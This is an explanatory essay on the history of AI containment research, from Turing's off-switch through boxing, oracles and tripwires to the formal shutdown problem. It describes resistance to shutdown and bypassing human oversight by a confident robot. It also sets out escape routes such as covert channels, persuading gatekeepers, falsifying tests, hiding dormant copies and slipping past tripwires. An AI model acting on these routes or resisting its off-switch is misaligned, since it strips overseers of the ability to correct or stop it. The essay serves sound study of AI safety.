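# Containing AI: from the single sealed machine to models that run in many places

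## What is AI containment, and what machine did its early advocates picture?

AI containment means limiting what an AI system can affect by restricting its surroundings: the computer it runs on, its connections to other computers, the people who read its output, and its power supply. Alignment, the other main approach to keeping AI safe, tries to shape the system's own goals. If that succeeds, the system does not need to be contained.

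Most ideas about containment are older than the systems people now want to contain. Early advocates proposed running an AI in an isolated environment with only a few monitored channels to the outside (boxing), fitting it with alarms, keeping an off-switch within reach and leaving the network cable unplugged. They mostly pictured one machine in one room with one keeper. AI companies now deploy something rather different, which takes a few terms to describe.

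A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. An instance is one running copy, working on one task or conversation, and a popular model runs as many instances at once. Most customers never hold the weights. Their software sends requests through an API, an interface to a model running on someone else's computers. An agent is a model placed in a program that lets it take many steps and use tools such as a browser or a command line, and a sandbox is a restricted virtual computer where the agent acts. "Switch off the AI" has therefore become ambiguous. It could mean stopping one instance or destroying every copy of the weights, and different people in different places control those.

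### Containment and alignment as separate safeguards

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew the relation between the two approaches as a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace how a nuclear plant might fail. They started from an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds people in all respects (a superintelligence) and listed six conditions that must all hold for it to cause a global catastrophe. On one branch, such a system is possible, somebody builds its first version, and containment fails. On the other, people fail to give the AI safe goals, it does not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it from acting on the unsafe ones.

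Harm requires both that containment fails and that the AI has harmful goals, so in theory either good containment or good goals would be enough to prevent it. In practice the two conditions are probably not independent, because an AI with harmful goals has a reason to try to break its containment.

Barrett and Baum used "containment" for any measure that keeps an AI from gaining a decisive advantage over humanity, including other AIs that hold it back. They used "confinement" only for restrictions built into the AI's own hardware or software. They did not treat confinement as safe by definition, and noted an argument that connecting an AI to the world could, in some circumstances, make it safer.

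*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) used a much stricter definition to reach a well-known impossibility result. It called a machine containable only if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans and lets it act otherwise. If a checking program could always tell, for any program and any input, whether running the program will harm people, it could also be used to tell whether any computation finishes. One would give it a program that carries out the computation first and then, if the computation ever finishes, does something harmful. But computer scientists have known since 1936 that no general method can tell whether every program finishes, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

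The proof is correct, but it applies to a very demanding kind of containment that blocks every harmful action and no harmless one. A perfect checker is unnecessary if the box lets nothing out, or if its keeper is willing to stop a lot of harmless activity to be sure of stopping the harmful kind. Alfonseca and colleagues also left room for approximate methods with some rate of error. The early advocates mostly had in mind cruder measures than a perfect checker, such as walls and switches.

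### From Turing's power switch to Bostrom's list

The first proposed way to contain AI was an off-switch. In a BBC radio talk in May 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing wondered where people would stand if machines came to think better than they do. He thought the species would feel greatly humbled even if people could keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments". His subject was human pride, and he mentioned the switch only in passing. He did not discuss who would control it or whether a clever machine would let them use it, though researchers later built formal models of the second problem.

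The computer Turing knew best was in Manchester. By his own count, its store held 174,380 binary digits, about 22 kilobytes, on magnetic tracks and electronic tubes. Anyone who wanted to stop it could walk up to it. But Turing had already explained in a 1950 paper that a thinking program need not belong to any particular machine, because one digital computer with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, can imitate any other. This sits awkwardly with the remark about the power, since a program that runs on any adequate computer can outlast the one that somebody switches off. In another talk from about the same time, he expected thinking machines to sharpen their wits by conversing with each other and eventually to take control.

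By the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler was arguing that people could confine superhuman machines physically or by rules, examine their results and use them safely. The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, replied that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house with only limited data access to the outside, held by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. One week for the masters would be some 19,000 years for the prisoner, who would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free.

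The argument assumes that the masters act on the machine's advice. A keeper who ignores everything the machine produces is safe from persuasion but gets no use from it, and much of the later writing on boxes is about how to get some use out of an AI without running that risk. Vinge also objected to building rules into the machine's mind, because rules strict enough to be safe would leave it weaker than an unrestricted rival, and competition would favour the rival. He thought, too, that a superhuman intelligence might not begin in a single machine. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as one, and confining a single machine would not help in that case.

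The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the fullest list of controls in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He divided them into motivation selection, which is close to what people now call alignment, and capability control, which limits what the AI can do. Capability control included boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires. *Superintelligence 13*, part of a reading group's guide to the book, explains how each was meant to work.

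Boxing reduces the AI's contact with the world. Physical boxing means no robotic arms and no spare devices. The philosopher John Danaher, explaining the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), added that the container might have to be a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating. People might control a stream of rewards, perhaps as cryptographic tokens that the AI could not award to itself, or make rewards lose value so fast that a long plot would not be worth the risk of discovery. The AI would still have to believe that people will deliver the rewards, and Bostrom recognized that it might not.

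Stunting means running the AI on slow hardware or giving it little information. It is hard to find a level at which the AI is both harmless and useful, since a capable system may infer a great deal from little information. A tripwire is a monitor that raises an alarm or stops the system when it detects a predefined sign of danger. It can track the AI's behavior, the abilities it has gained or its internal content. Operators can also add a "honey pot", a tempting opportunity that a well-behaved system would leave alone.

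The four methods require, respectively, a machine to put in the cage, a processor to slow down, a reward channel that the keepers control, and a process that the tripwire can stop. Bostrom told Popular Science, for *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won’t Kill Us*, that limits on capability could help in the early stages of development, but that nobody should expect to keep a superintelligent genie "locked up in its bottle forever, or even for a short time". *Superintelligence 13* also warns that boxing, stunting and tripwires may only work until somebody less careful builds an AI without them and it overtakes the one in the box.

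### One system in a basement, or many across an economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether there would be one dangerous machine to contain. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their blog posts on the question from late 2008 and the transcript of a live debate from 2011. "Foom" is their word for a sudden jump in an AI's abilities. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the two men's predictions, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, as expecting a "fast, local increase in capability" over weeks or hours, not decades. His main reason was that an AI able to improve its own design would get better at improving it. The steady growth of human technology, which unchanging human brains produced, would then be a poor guide to what happens next. He also observed that AI projects of the time shared little with one another, since each team mostly wrote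 its own code, and so looked more like separate species than like firms in a market.

Robin Hanson, an economist, thought that useful innovation nearly always comes from many small insights that accumulate across a large community. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. If any small group was going to pull far ahead of everyone else by improving its own tools, it was that one, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson estimated that Yudkowsky's scenario required growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude within about a week. Yudkowsky did not accept the figure. He had in mind some years of work to reach a critical point, followed by a steep climb of two to six orders of magnitude to advanced nanotechnology.

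In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky used the best-known phrase from the exchange, saying that he and his colleagues tended to picture "a brain in a box in a basement". He admitted that he had stolen the phrase. In this scenario, a small team in a basement uses a few new insights to build an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Hanson compared this to Captain Nemo inventing a whole submarine technology on a private island, though he granted that there was some chance of it and that somebody should work on the problem. The phrase describes where a dangerous AI would come from, not a plan for containing it.

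Yudkowsky himself pictured the AI spreading beyond the basement. In a December 2008 post, he imagined a system on a cluster of a thousand processors, improving so slowly that its next round of changes would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or perhaps just rents a bigger cloud. He wrote of an AI spreading onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. He still imagined the extra hardware feeding one system, and was much more willing to give up the single location than the single AI, because he doubted that many separate minds could match one large one.

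Hanson assumed that people would copy machine minds. Computing changes location as costs change, and he was more aware of these shifts than most. He recalled that in the 1970s many people expected everyone to share time on a few huge computers, but people ended up using personal computers instead. By 2008, he remarked that computing was "getting less local" again.

This disagreement matters a lot for containment. If one system surges ahead, its keepers have only that system to contain, and containment has to hold only for a short period. If progress instead spreads through an economy, there are many systems with many owners, and containing one of them perfectly changes little. Hanson therefore put more emphasis on bringing AIs into the laws and institutions that already keep peace between people.

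Drexler returned to the subject in 2019 with *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and offered a third picture. He described advanced AI as a large and growing collection of services, each doing a bounded job such as translating a text or designing a circuit. The collection as a whole would have general ability, but no single service would need plans of its own. Unlike Hanson, who had argued about where progress happens, Drexler was describing what the product would look like. In his picture there is no single machine to seal in a box, and keeping the services safe is largely a matter of limiting the task, time and resources each one gets. Drexler allowed that people could still build broad, self-directed agents, but argued that they could have most of the benefits without doing so.

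### Five assumptions about where the AI is

The following assumptions are reconstructed from what boxes, tripwires and switches need in order to work. Nobody in this early literature listed them, and it would be unfair to read them as forecasts, because Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom all feared that a capable AI would get out. Yudkowsky described it spreading across networks. They treated a single location as the starting condition, which containment had to preserve for as long as it could.

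1. The AI is in one place. A visitor could ask to see it, and someone could point to a cabinet in a locked room. Slides from MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the requirement explicit: a container for an advanced AI runs only the code its keepers want, "in the places you want".

2. It exists as one copy. Burning the only manuscript of a novel destroys the novel, while burning one printed copy does nothing of the kind. Turning off the power works as a control only in the first case. This is a separate condition from the first, since a single system can spread over thousands of computers and a single cabinet can hold several copies.

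3. It has few channels. Think of one screen and one keyboard, with a guard who reads every line before anybody acts on it. Bloom and Multicore, in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a wiki article, define boxing as isolating a powerful AI from the world at large, "save for limited communication with its human liaison". The guard can only keep up if there is not much to read. Designs for an "oracle", an AI that does nothing except answer questions, push this assumption furthest.

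4. It has one keeper, as a small jail might have one warden with one set of keys. The liaison in that definition is singular, and so is the gatekeeper in the AI-box experiment, a role-play in which one person tries to talk another into opening the box. A political scientist who joined the discussion under *Superintelligence 13* complained about how often the other commenters wrote "we". Real politics, he or she pointed out, always includes a "them": rival states, and even rival agencies within one state, some of them less careful than others.

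5. It is cheap to stop. A laboratory can halt an experiment on a Friday afternoon and nobody outside the building will notice. Brian Clegg, who reviewed Bostrom's book, thought that it gave too little attention to simply pulling the plug, "if necessary by shutting down the power station" that feeds the AI. Another commenter in the same reading group imagined stopping an AI that was already out of control, and thought it would take switching off all computers and networks for days, with companies worth trillions bankrupt and millions of people dead. Neither of them offered a calculation. They were pricing different things, one a machine with a known power supply and the other a program that might be running anywhere.

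## How was a sealed box supposed to hold an AI?

Computer scientists were trying to confine programs more than a decade before Drexler suggested confining an AI. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) stated the task in a form that later writers on AI boxes borrowed. Butler Lampson, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, was thinking about customers who run other people's programs on shared computers, not about intelligent machines. A customer using a program that prepares tax returns, for example, has to give it private figures and worries that it will pass them to its owner. If the program gets the tax wrong, the customer has the return as evidence, but a leak usually leaves no sign. Confining the program means ensuring that it can send information only to the customer.

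The program can leak the figures in obvious ways, such as saving them in a file that its owner will open later or sending the owner a message. Lampson also listed much odder leaks. If the owner gets a copy of the customer's bill, the amount can encode a little of the data. The program can also switch between heavy calculation and heavy use of the disk, and a second program on the same machine can read the pattern from changes in the machine's performance. This signal is noisy and may be very slow, but information theory provides codes that get a message through any such channel, however small the effect.

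Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel because it is meant to carry information, and the change in performance a covert channel because it is not. In *The AI containment problem*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy describes how an AI that controls its processor's cooling fan could use the fan as a covert channel to send Morse code.

The safest rule is total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program. Lampson thought this impractical, because even reading from a disk involves the operating system. He therefore let a confined program use other programs if they are also confined or the customer trusts them. The customer has to trust the operating system, which must block every channel. Bills and changes in performance can also leak information, so Lampson let the customer fix in advance what goes into these channels. The customer works out the bill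 from published prices, and the operating system slows the program down or adds pointless disk activity until its behaviour matches what the customer specified. This can waste a lot of computing time, so a customer who will accept a small leak can instead limit how much information the covert channels carry. Lampson admitted that there was probably no rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

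Lampson promised only that a confined program could not leak, not that it would still work. He also treated confinement as a constraint that somebody imposes on a program when it runs, whatever the program is like inside. The idea is attractive for AI because the people confining an AI do not have to understand it. But Lampson's program could speak freely to one person, the customer, and his rules do not protect the customer from what it says, which is much of the danger with an AI.

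### An AI that only answers questions

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines the oracle design and ways of controlling it. The whole AI stays inside the boundary and answers questions, and the people who asked carry out anything that needs doing. An oracle asked for a bridge would produce a plan, and engineers would decide whether to build it. This answers part of Vinge's objection to confinement, because people get some use out of the AI without letting it act directly on the world.

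The three concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Even a perfectly sealed AI affects the world through its answers. The plan for the bridge may contain a step whose purpose nobody notices, and the most valuable answers are often the hardest for people to check. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a related paper by Armstrong, warned of traps and of social engineering, which means tricking people into doing what an attacker wants. It also warned that people might become dependent on the oracle.

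The same paper nevertheless called oracles "strictly safer than general AIs", partly because their keepers can add further precautions. This is hard to dispute if it means that a particular AI is safer without the ability to act. It is less obvious if the box leads people to build a more capable AI than they would otherwise have dared to, or to check its answers less carefully.

The oracle depends on having few channels more than on any of the other four assumptions. It also needs something close to one keeper, because the arrangement fails if anyone asking questions connects the answers directly to a machine that acts on them. And it needs to be the only copy, or at least to have no copy outside the box, because restricting the oracle doesn't restrict a copy that someone else is running as an agent.

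### A leakproof world and a one-bit answer

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered a stricter arrangement, in which people would first create AI inside a simulated world and let no information out. He explained that a completely leakproof world would be useless, because an AI must have some effect on people to be of any interest to them, and even watching it lets information out. The people watching could also release the AI, and a sufficiently intelligent one that understands human psychology may get them to do so through what it says, or just through what they see it do. Its keepers would therefore have to stop information from leaking in as well. The AI might learn something about its designers even from quirks in the design of the simulated world.

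Chalmers thought that confining an AI to a virtual world would almost certainly fail against a superintelligence, but he still saw reasons to do it. He expected it to give people at least some time to observe earlier, weaker systems, and he judged it safer than starting with robots. He also worried about turning the simulation off. If the AIs inside were conscious, he thought this would be a form of genocide, so he suggested slowing the simulation's clock instead.

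In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) set out to make Chalmers's idea precise and propose a workable protocol. If some information has to come out, the practical question is how little the keepers can manage with. His answer was to ask only "safe questions", which a human could answer without the AI's help, given enough time. In his example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer and no reason to prefer either, and each would take about three years to develop and test. If only one of them works, choosing at random wastes a year and a half on average. A truthful AI could save that time by saying which to try first.

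The AI stays inside the boundary and sends out one yes-or-no answer, which the scientist reads. A group of experts can check beforehand that the question is safe. In the strictest version, simple programs that cannot release the AI handle all contact with it. Yampolskiy believed the protocol would be secure against leaks even if the AI knew exactly how it worked, because a single answer leaves so little room for a hidden message.

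The restriction that makes the question safe also removes much of the reason for asking a superintelligence, because people can only learn what they could eventually have found out for themselves. Short answers can also still do harm. A lying AI would always send the scientist to the wrong cure first, wasting three years, which is worse than tossing a coin. Even without sending its keepers a single sentence, the AI has a good deal of influence over where their research goes if they rely on it for hundreds of such choices.

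The protocol takes the assumption of few channels to its extreme. It also needs a keeper who can follow the rules for years while knowing that a slightly longer answer would be much more useful. A single stubborn committee might manage this, but competing laboratories, each with its own AI, probably would not.

### How much can get through?

The width of a channel can be measured in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely answers, and a choice among N possible messages carries at most log₂ N bits. An oracle that picks each reply from a fixed list of 1,000 answers can pass at most about 10 bits per reply, or about 1,000 bits over 100 replies. That is enough for about 125 characters of ordinary computer text, at 8 bits each.

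A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens, each token can carry up to 17 bits. An agent that writes a million tokens can therefore convey up to 17 million bits, about 17,000 times as many as the oracle's hundred replies.

These numbers are upper bounds on information. Real writing carries far less than 17 bits per token, because much of it is predictable from what came before. The numbers also don't measure harm. A million tokens of dull code may do no damage, while one bit can do a lot if somebody has already agreed to act on it, for example by giving a patient one of two drugs depending on its value.

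The bound holds only if the keepers have counted every channel. Suppose the oracle can choose when to reply, and someone outside can distinguish 60 different delays. Each reply then carries nearly 6 extra bits, which gives the channel over 50% more capacity than the list of answers suggests. Lampson's remedy would be to hold every reply until a fixed time.

Running many copies also lets more information out, even if every copy obeys the rule. If a million instances of the 1,000-answer oracle each reply once to a different customer, together they pass about 10 million bits. No single guard could read all of it, and each customer would see only one of 1,000 possible answers.

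### A laboratory container with several walls

Researchers who are still building an AI cannot limit it to a list of permitted answers, because they have to run tests, look at the results and change the program. James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy designed a container for this work in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) and developed it in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017). They wanted developers to test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can perform most cognitive tasks about as well as a person, before anyone used it, but saw that the tests themselves might be dangerous. A system trying to get out would have reason to falsify the results, persuade the testers that it was safe, or leave dormant copies of itself in the hardware.

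They expected the AI to need many computers, most likely a cluster in a single data centre, connected to each other but not to the internet. On each computer, the AI would run with few privileges, alongside an enforcement program that had many. Several kinds of barrier would surround the AI. A programming language can prevent a program from introducing new code, an operating system can refuse most of its requests, and a virtual machine can confine it to a simulated computer inside the real one. The AI could reach an outer layer only after breaking through all the inner ones. If the alarms between the layers worked, the developers could stop it before it got any further.

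The barriers should be of different kinds so that one mistake does not open them all. Babcock and colleagues had good reason to expect mistakes, because every major sandboxing or virtualization product they examined had had a critical vulnerability discovered within the previous two years. The graphics chips that run modern AI were a particular problem because their driver software is complicated and needs deep access to the machine, and the researchers were not sure how best to deal with this. Disconnecting the laboratory from the internet was not enough either, since it does not protect the tests, the monitors or the hardware from tampering.

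Test results and records of the AI's behaviour cross the boundary, and a small, carefully screened and trained staff reads them. A small staff is easier to manage, but it also means that the same few people face whatever trickery the AI can produce. One of them might release the AI deliberately because they believe it is right, or somebody might release it by accident by plugging in a device without understanding what it would do.

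Babcock and colleagues hoped to make persuasion harder by controlling what the AI learned, such as by keeping psychology books and manuals for its own hardware away from it. But they recognized that an AI needs information about people to learn what people value. Language models have since made this precaution much harder to take, because they learn from enormous collections of human writing and developers have usually given up on keeping them ignorant before testing begins.

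How strong the container should be depended on how much inconvenience researchers would accept. "Heavy" containment is meant to hold even a superintelligence. It includes limiting the AI to yes-or-no answers, as Yampolskiy proposed, putting the data centre somewhere very hard to reach, and running the AI in encrypted form so that the machine never decrypts the data the AI works on. "Light" containment uses convenient tools, such as firewalls and ordinary sandboxes, and is for teams that don't think they are close to AGI but may be wrong. "Medium" containment adds modest burdens, for example by preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs.

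Developers in a race would probably rule out heavy containment, because anyone who used it would fall behind. This is a problem for the whole approach, since the strongest boxes are the ones a developer is least likely to use when powerful AI is near and a competitor is ahead.

This design relies on almost all of the five assumptions. It can contain an AI spread over many computers, but only if they are in one data centre run by one staff. There must be no copy elsewhere, so espionage, which worried Babcock and colleagues, is a serious threat because a stolen copy would be outside the container. The staff must control a limited set of channels and be able to shut everything down when an alarm sounds, which is reasonable for a laboratory test but much less so for a service with paying customers. Babcock and colleagues wanted a safe place to develop systems that would learn human values and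 would also help people correct the systems' faults, or at least not resist. They thought only a system with both properties could do without the box, and they never offered containment as a long-term solution.

### Can the gatekeeper hold out?

Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment is the best-known argument that the human gatekeeper is the weak point. In this role-play, as Bloom and Multicore describe it, the players communicate by text chat. Yudkowsky played the AI and reported that he had persuaded some of his gatekeepers to let him out. If a human can do this through text alone, a far more intelligent machine should find it easier.

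The experiment proves little. Most of the logs are unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell which arguments worked or whether they would work on other people. There were only a few games, and the gatekeepers knew that no dangerous machine was on the other end. At most, the reports suggest that intending to say no is not a reliable safeguard. They cannot be used to estimate how often a trained guard with real responsibilities would give in.

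In *Catching Treacherous Turn* (2021), Alexey Turchin pointed out that the game also leaves out most of what a competent keeper would do. In the game, the AI's wish to leave is plain from the start, and in a real laboratory that alone should be reason enough to turn it off. He proposed that no single person should have the authority to open the box, that a group should discuss anything the AI says, and that delays should give the group time to think. These precautions are sensible, and institutions already take similar ones with other dangerous technology, but they help less against an AI that never asks to leave and gives good advice for a year.

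### What the impossibility theorem leaves open

Alfonseca and colleagues raised what looks like a more serious objection, because they proved that no checker can predict harm correctly for every program and every input. Their theorem does not rule out correct predictions for particular programs. Any programmer can prove that a program that counts to ten and stops will finish, although no method settles that question for all programs. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argued that people cannot fully control advanced AI, but granted that they can verify every aspect of a program that only plays tic-tac-toe.

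Unlike a tic-tac-toe program, a powerful AI may be able to carry out any computation a user describes. With unlimited time and memory, asking about this one program and all its possible inputs would then amount to asking about all programs again. A real box has a limited amount of both. If a timer cuts the power after an hour, every computation inside has finished or stopped by then. Predicting whether one of them will do harm within the hour may still be extremely difficult, but the theorem does not make it impossible.

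A box like Lampson's doesn't depend on predicting whether a program will do harm, because his operating system restricts what any program can send. The theorem doesn't rule out a secure box for a particular program, but it doesn't show that anyone can build one.

Yampolskiy assumed a single AI and called this a simplification. He reasoned that several AIs are harder to make safe than one, so if people cannot make one safe, there is no need to analyse the harder case. The simplification works only when arguing that AI cannot be made safe, because successfully boxing one AI would not show how to box a million.

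### Fifty ideas for one box

Turchin tried to describe the best box anyone could build, regardless of cost. He collected more than 50 ideas and arranged them in four levels, modelled on the defences of a nuclear power plant. The first level is designing the AI to be safe to begin with. The second is monitoring it for a "treacherous turn" and shutting it down at once if one occurs. Bostrom uses this term for the moment when an AI that has seemed cooperative starts to act against its keepers. The third level is the box itself, and the fourth consists of last resorts for stopping an AI that has escaped.

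Using several levels is meant to make a complete failure less likely. If each of the four fails one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all four fail together only one time in 10,000. Turchin acknowledged Yudkowsky's objection to multiplying probabilities in this way. Unlike a reactor, an AI might look for a route past its safety systems, and one clever enough to defeat the first level is more likely to defeat the rest. The levels may also share a weakness, such as an operator who can disable them all.

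He gave the box on its own something like a 10 per cent chance of stopping a malevolent AI, and thought that keepers who needed it had most likely failed already. Some of his ideas for isolation were extreme, such as putting the AI on the Moon, or on Mars, where the signal delay would prevent quick access to websites. Others relied on the AI's size. An AI of several petabytes could not easily be copied out over an ordinary connection, but he put GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, at about 175 gigabytes, small enough to be carried out on a flash drive.

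The scheme also depended on using the AI rarely. Turchin imagined an oracle with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic error with each use. After 1,000 uses, there would still be a 90 per cent chance of having avoided a catastrophe. That chance would fall to 37 per cent after 10,000 uses and about 1 in 22,000 after 100,000. The error rate was only an illustration, but this kind of rationing can't work for a chatbot that gets 100,000 requests within minutes.

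A few years later, in an online discussion of containment, Turchin wrote that most of the ideas in his scheme were unlikely to work now that there were many chat instances and open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. The one he thought might still work was the "landmine", which is a secret word or puzzle that stops an AI when the AI comes across it. A landmine, if anyone could make one, might stop any copy that read it, whereas a wall protects only the place where it is built. But the landmine would have to work even on copies whose owners had been free to train the weakness away.

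## How were tripwires and off-switches supposed to work?

Turchin's landmine is an unusual tripwire because the AI sets it off by reading something. Most proposed tripwires are separate monitoring programs. Babcock and colleagues sorted the ones they wanted in their laboratory container by what each one monitors.

Semantic tripwires monitor the AI's thoughts and plans. One might stop the AI if it starts planning to deceive its developers. Programmers already use a much simpler version, a line of code that halts a program if a condition that should always be true is false. But writing such a check for an AI's plans requires knowing how the AI stores them, and in 2017 most of the algorithms for a general AI did not exist yet. Babcock and colleagues thought it was too early to design semantic tripwires in detail. A rough version is now possible because many language models write out their reasoning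 in words that a monitoring system can read.

Technical tripwires monitor how the AI's program runs, not what the AI is thinking. For example, they might detect that the AI has modified itself, whatever algorithm it uses. Intrusion detection systems from ordinary computer security look for code running where it should not, and could serve as the alarms between the container's layers.

An AI that can read all of its own memory might study the tripwires and find a way around them, and one with full control of its hardware could remove them. Babcock and colleagues therefore wanted a barrier between the AI and the tripwires.

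They also warned that developers might ignore or disable a tripwire that seems to give false alarms, with disastrous results. If a laboratory runs 50 tests a day and a tripwire goes off wrongly in one test out of 100, the staff get a false alarm every other day on average, or about 180 a year, and a real alarm may look just like the rest. They could make the tripwire less sensitive, but it would then miss more real problems. A small team with one machine can investigate every alarm, which is much harder for a company with millions of sessions to monitor.

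Even a perfect alarm achieves little if the AI can prevent its keepers from stopping it.

### Why would a machine resist its off-switch?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the example of a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee to explain the problem. The robot doesn't fear death, but it can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off. If it is intelligent enough to understand this, it has a reason to disable the switch. Russell thinks the same is true of a machine trying to cure cancer or calculate the digits of pi.

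In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) turned this into a theorem about an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, press it, or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. If six conditions hold, the agent will try to prevent a press when it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will press the button itself when it prefers what it expects to happen after a press. It will leave the button alone only if its preferences are exactly balanced, which is hard to arrange in an agent that is also good at its job.

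Most of the conditions are standard in decision theory. One, for example, is that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another is that the agent cares about the results of tampering with the button, but not about the tampering itself. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the argument settles much, and gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when told to. An AI might similarly prefer to keep working, but prefer to stop once somebody asks.

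Thorstad also points out that an AI may have several goals, and one of them may be to respect what people want. A catastrophe would also hinder many goals, so an AI may have its own reasons not to cause one. This is a good reply to the claim that every capable AI must resist shutdown. It doesn't help with the coffee robot, which has only one goal, and developers can't yet be sure how closely their systems resemble that robot.

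### Learning as if nobody will press the button

A robot can also learn to avoid its off-switch by trial and error, without understanding what the switch does. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) imagines a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, somebody has to shut it down and carry it in. The robot earns nothing on those trips, so going outside earns only 0.5 on average and it learns to stay indoors. Its owners wanted to keep it dry but accidentally taught it to avoid the more important job. A more capable robot might learn to disable the off-switch instead.

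In Orseau and Armstrong's solution, the operator's button temporarily overrides the robot's behaviour, for example by making it stand still, but the robot sees this as its own decision. The robot must also learn in a way that ignores these overrides. They call a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as well as it would if nobody were going to interrupt it again.

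Whether a robot has this property depends on a detail of how it learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step they move the estimate towards a target, where r is the reward the robot has just received, s′ is its new situation and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

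- Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) for any available action a′
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the robot actually takes next

When an operator forces the robot to stand still in the rain, Sarsa uses the value of standing still to update its estimate of going outside, so it learns to rate going outside lower. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action, even if the robot did not take it, so the interruption has no lasting effect on what it learns. This makes Q-learning safely interruptible, unlike Sarsa. Orseau and Armstrong fixed Sarsa by having it use an action the robot would have chosen itself instead of the forced one.

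They were unsure about methods that adjust the robot's behaviour directly, without such a table. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for safety problems, lists one family of these, policy-gradient methods, as not safely interruptible, though a simple change can sometimes fix them. This matters because developers have mostly used them to train language models with rewards.

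Orseau and Armstrong also proved that an idealised agent, which learns to do well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate, can be made safely interruptible. No one could build this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent learner must resist its off-switch.

The guarantee applies only in the long run, and only if the robot keeps trying every action in every situation. If the operator could always stop it, it might never explore enough, so early in training the button sometimes has to do nothing. Under one schedule that the proof allows, a press would take effect about 93 per cent of the time after a million steps, though other schedules do better. Interruptions that the robot knows about in advance, such as a shutdown every night at 2 a.m., may need a completely different solution, because the robot should prepare for them and can hardly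 do that while assuming they will never happen.

### Can uncertainty make a robot accept its off-switch?

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) wanted a robot with a positive reason to leave its switch alone. Their robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. When it has thought of an action, it can take it immediately, bypassing the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer by proposing the action to the human and letting her either allow it or press the switch.

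Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so if the robot had to decide alone, it would switch itself off and get 0. If it defers to a human who always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

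The human is useful to the robot because it can learn something about the action from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by deferring to a human who always judges correctly, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. It gains nothing in this way from a switch that lightning might trip at random, because the shutdown would be unrelated to whether the action was good.

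Real people make mistakes. If the human errs one time in five, she allows a good action with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, which is still better than 0. In this example the robot should defer as long as she errs less than about 43 per cent of the time.

The result changes when the robot is more confident.

| What the robot believes about the action | Act immediately | Switch itself off | Defer to a human who never errs | Defer to a human who errs one time in five |
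|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 with probability 0.6, −20 with probability 0.4 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| +10 with probability 0.9, −20 with probability 0.1 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 6.8 |
| +10 for certain | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

A robot that is certain of its estimate gains nothing by deferring. A perfect human would only confirm what the robot already believes, and a fallible one would sometimes stop an action the robot is sure is good, lowering its score by 2 points on average. Even a robot that is only 90 per cent sure does slightly better by bypassing a human who errs one time in five. The robot's choice depends on how confident it is, whether or not it is right, so an overconfident robot will bypass its switch when people most need it.

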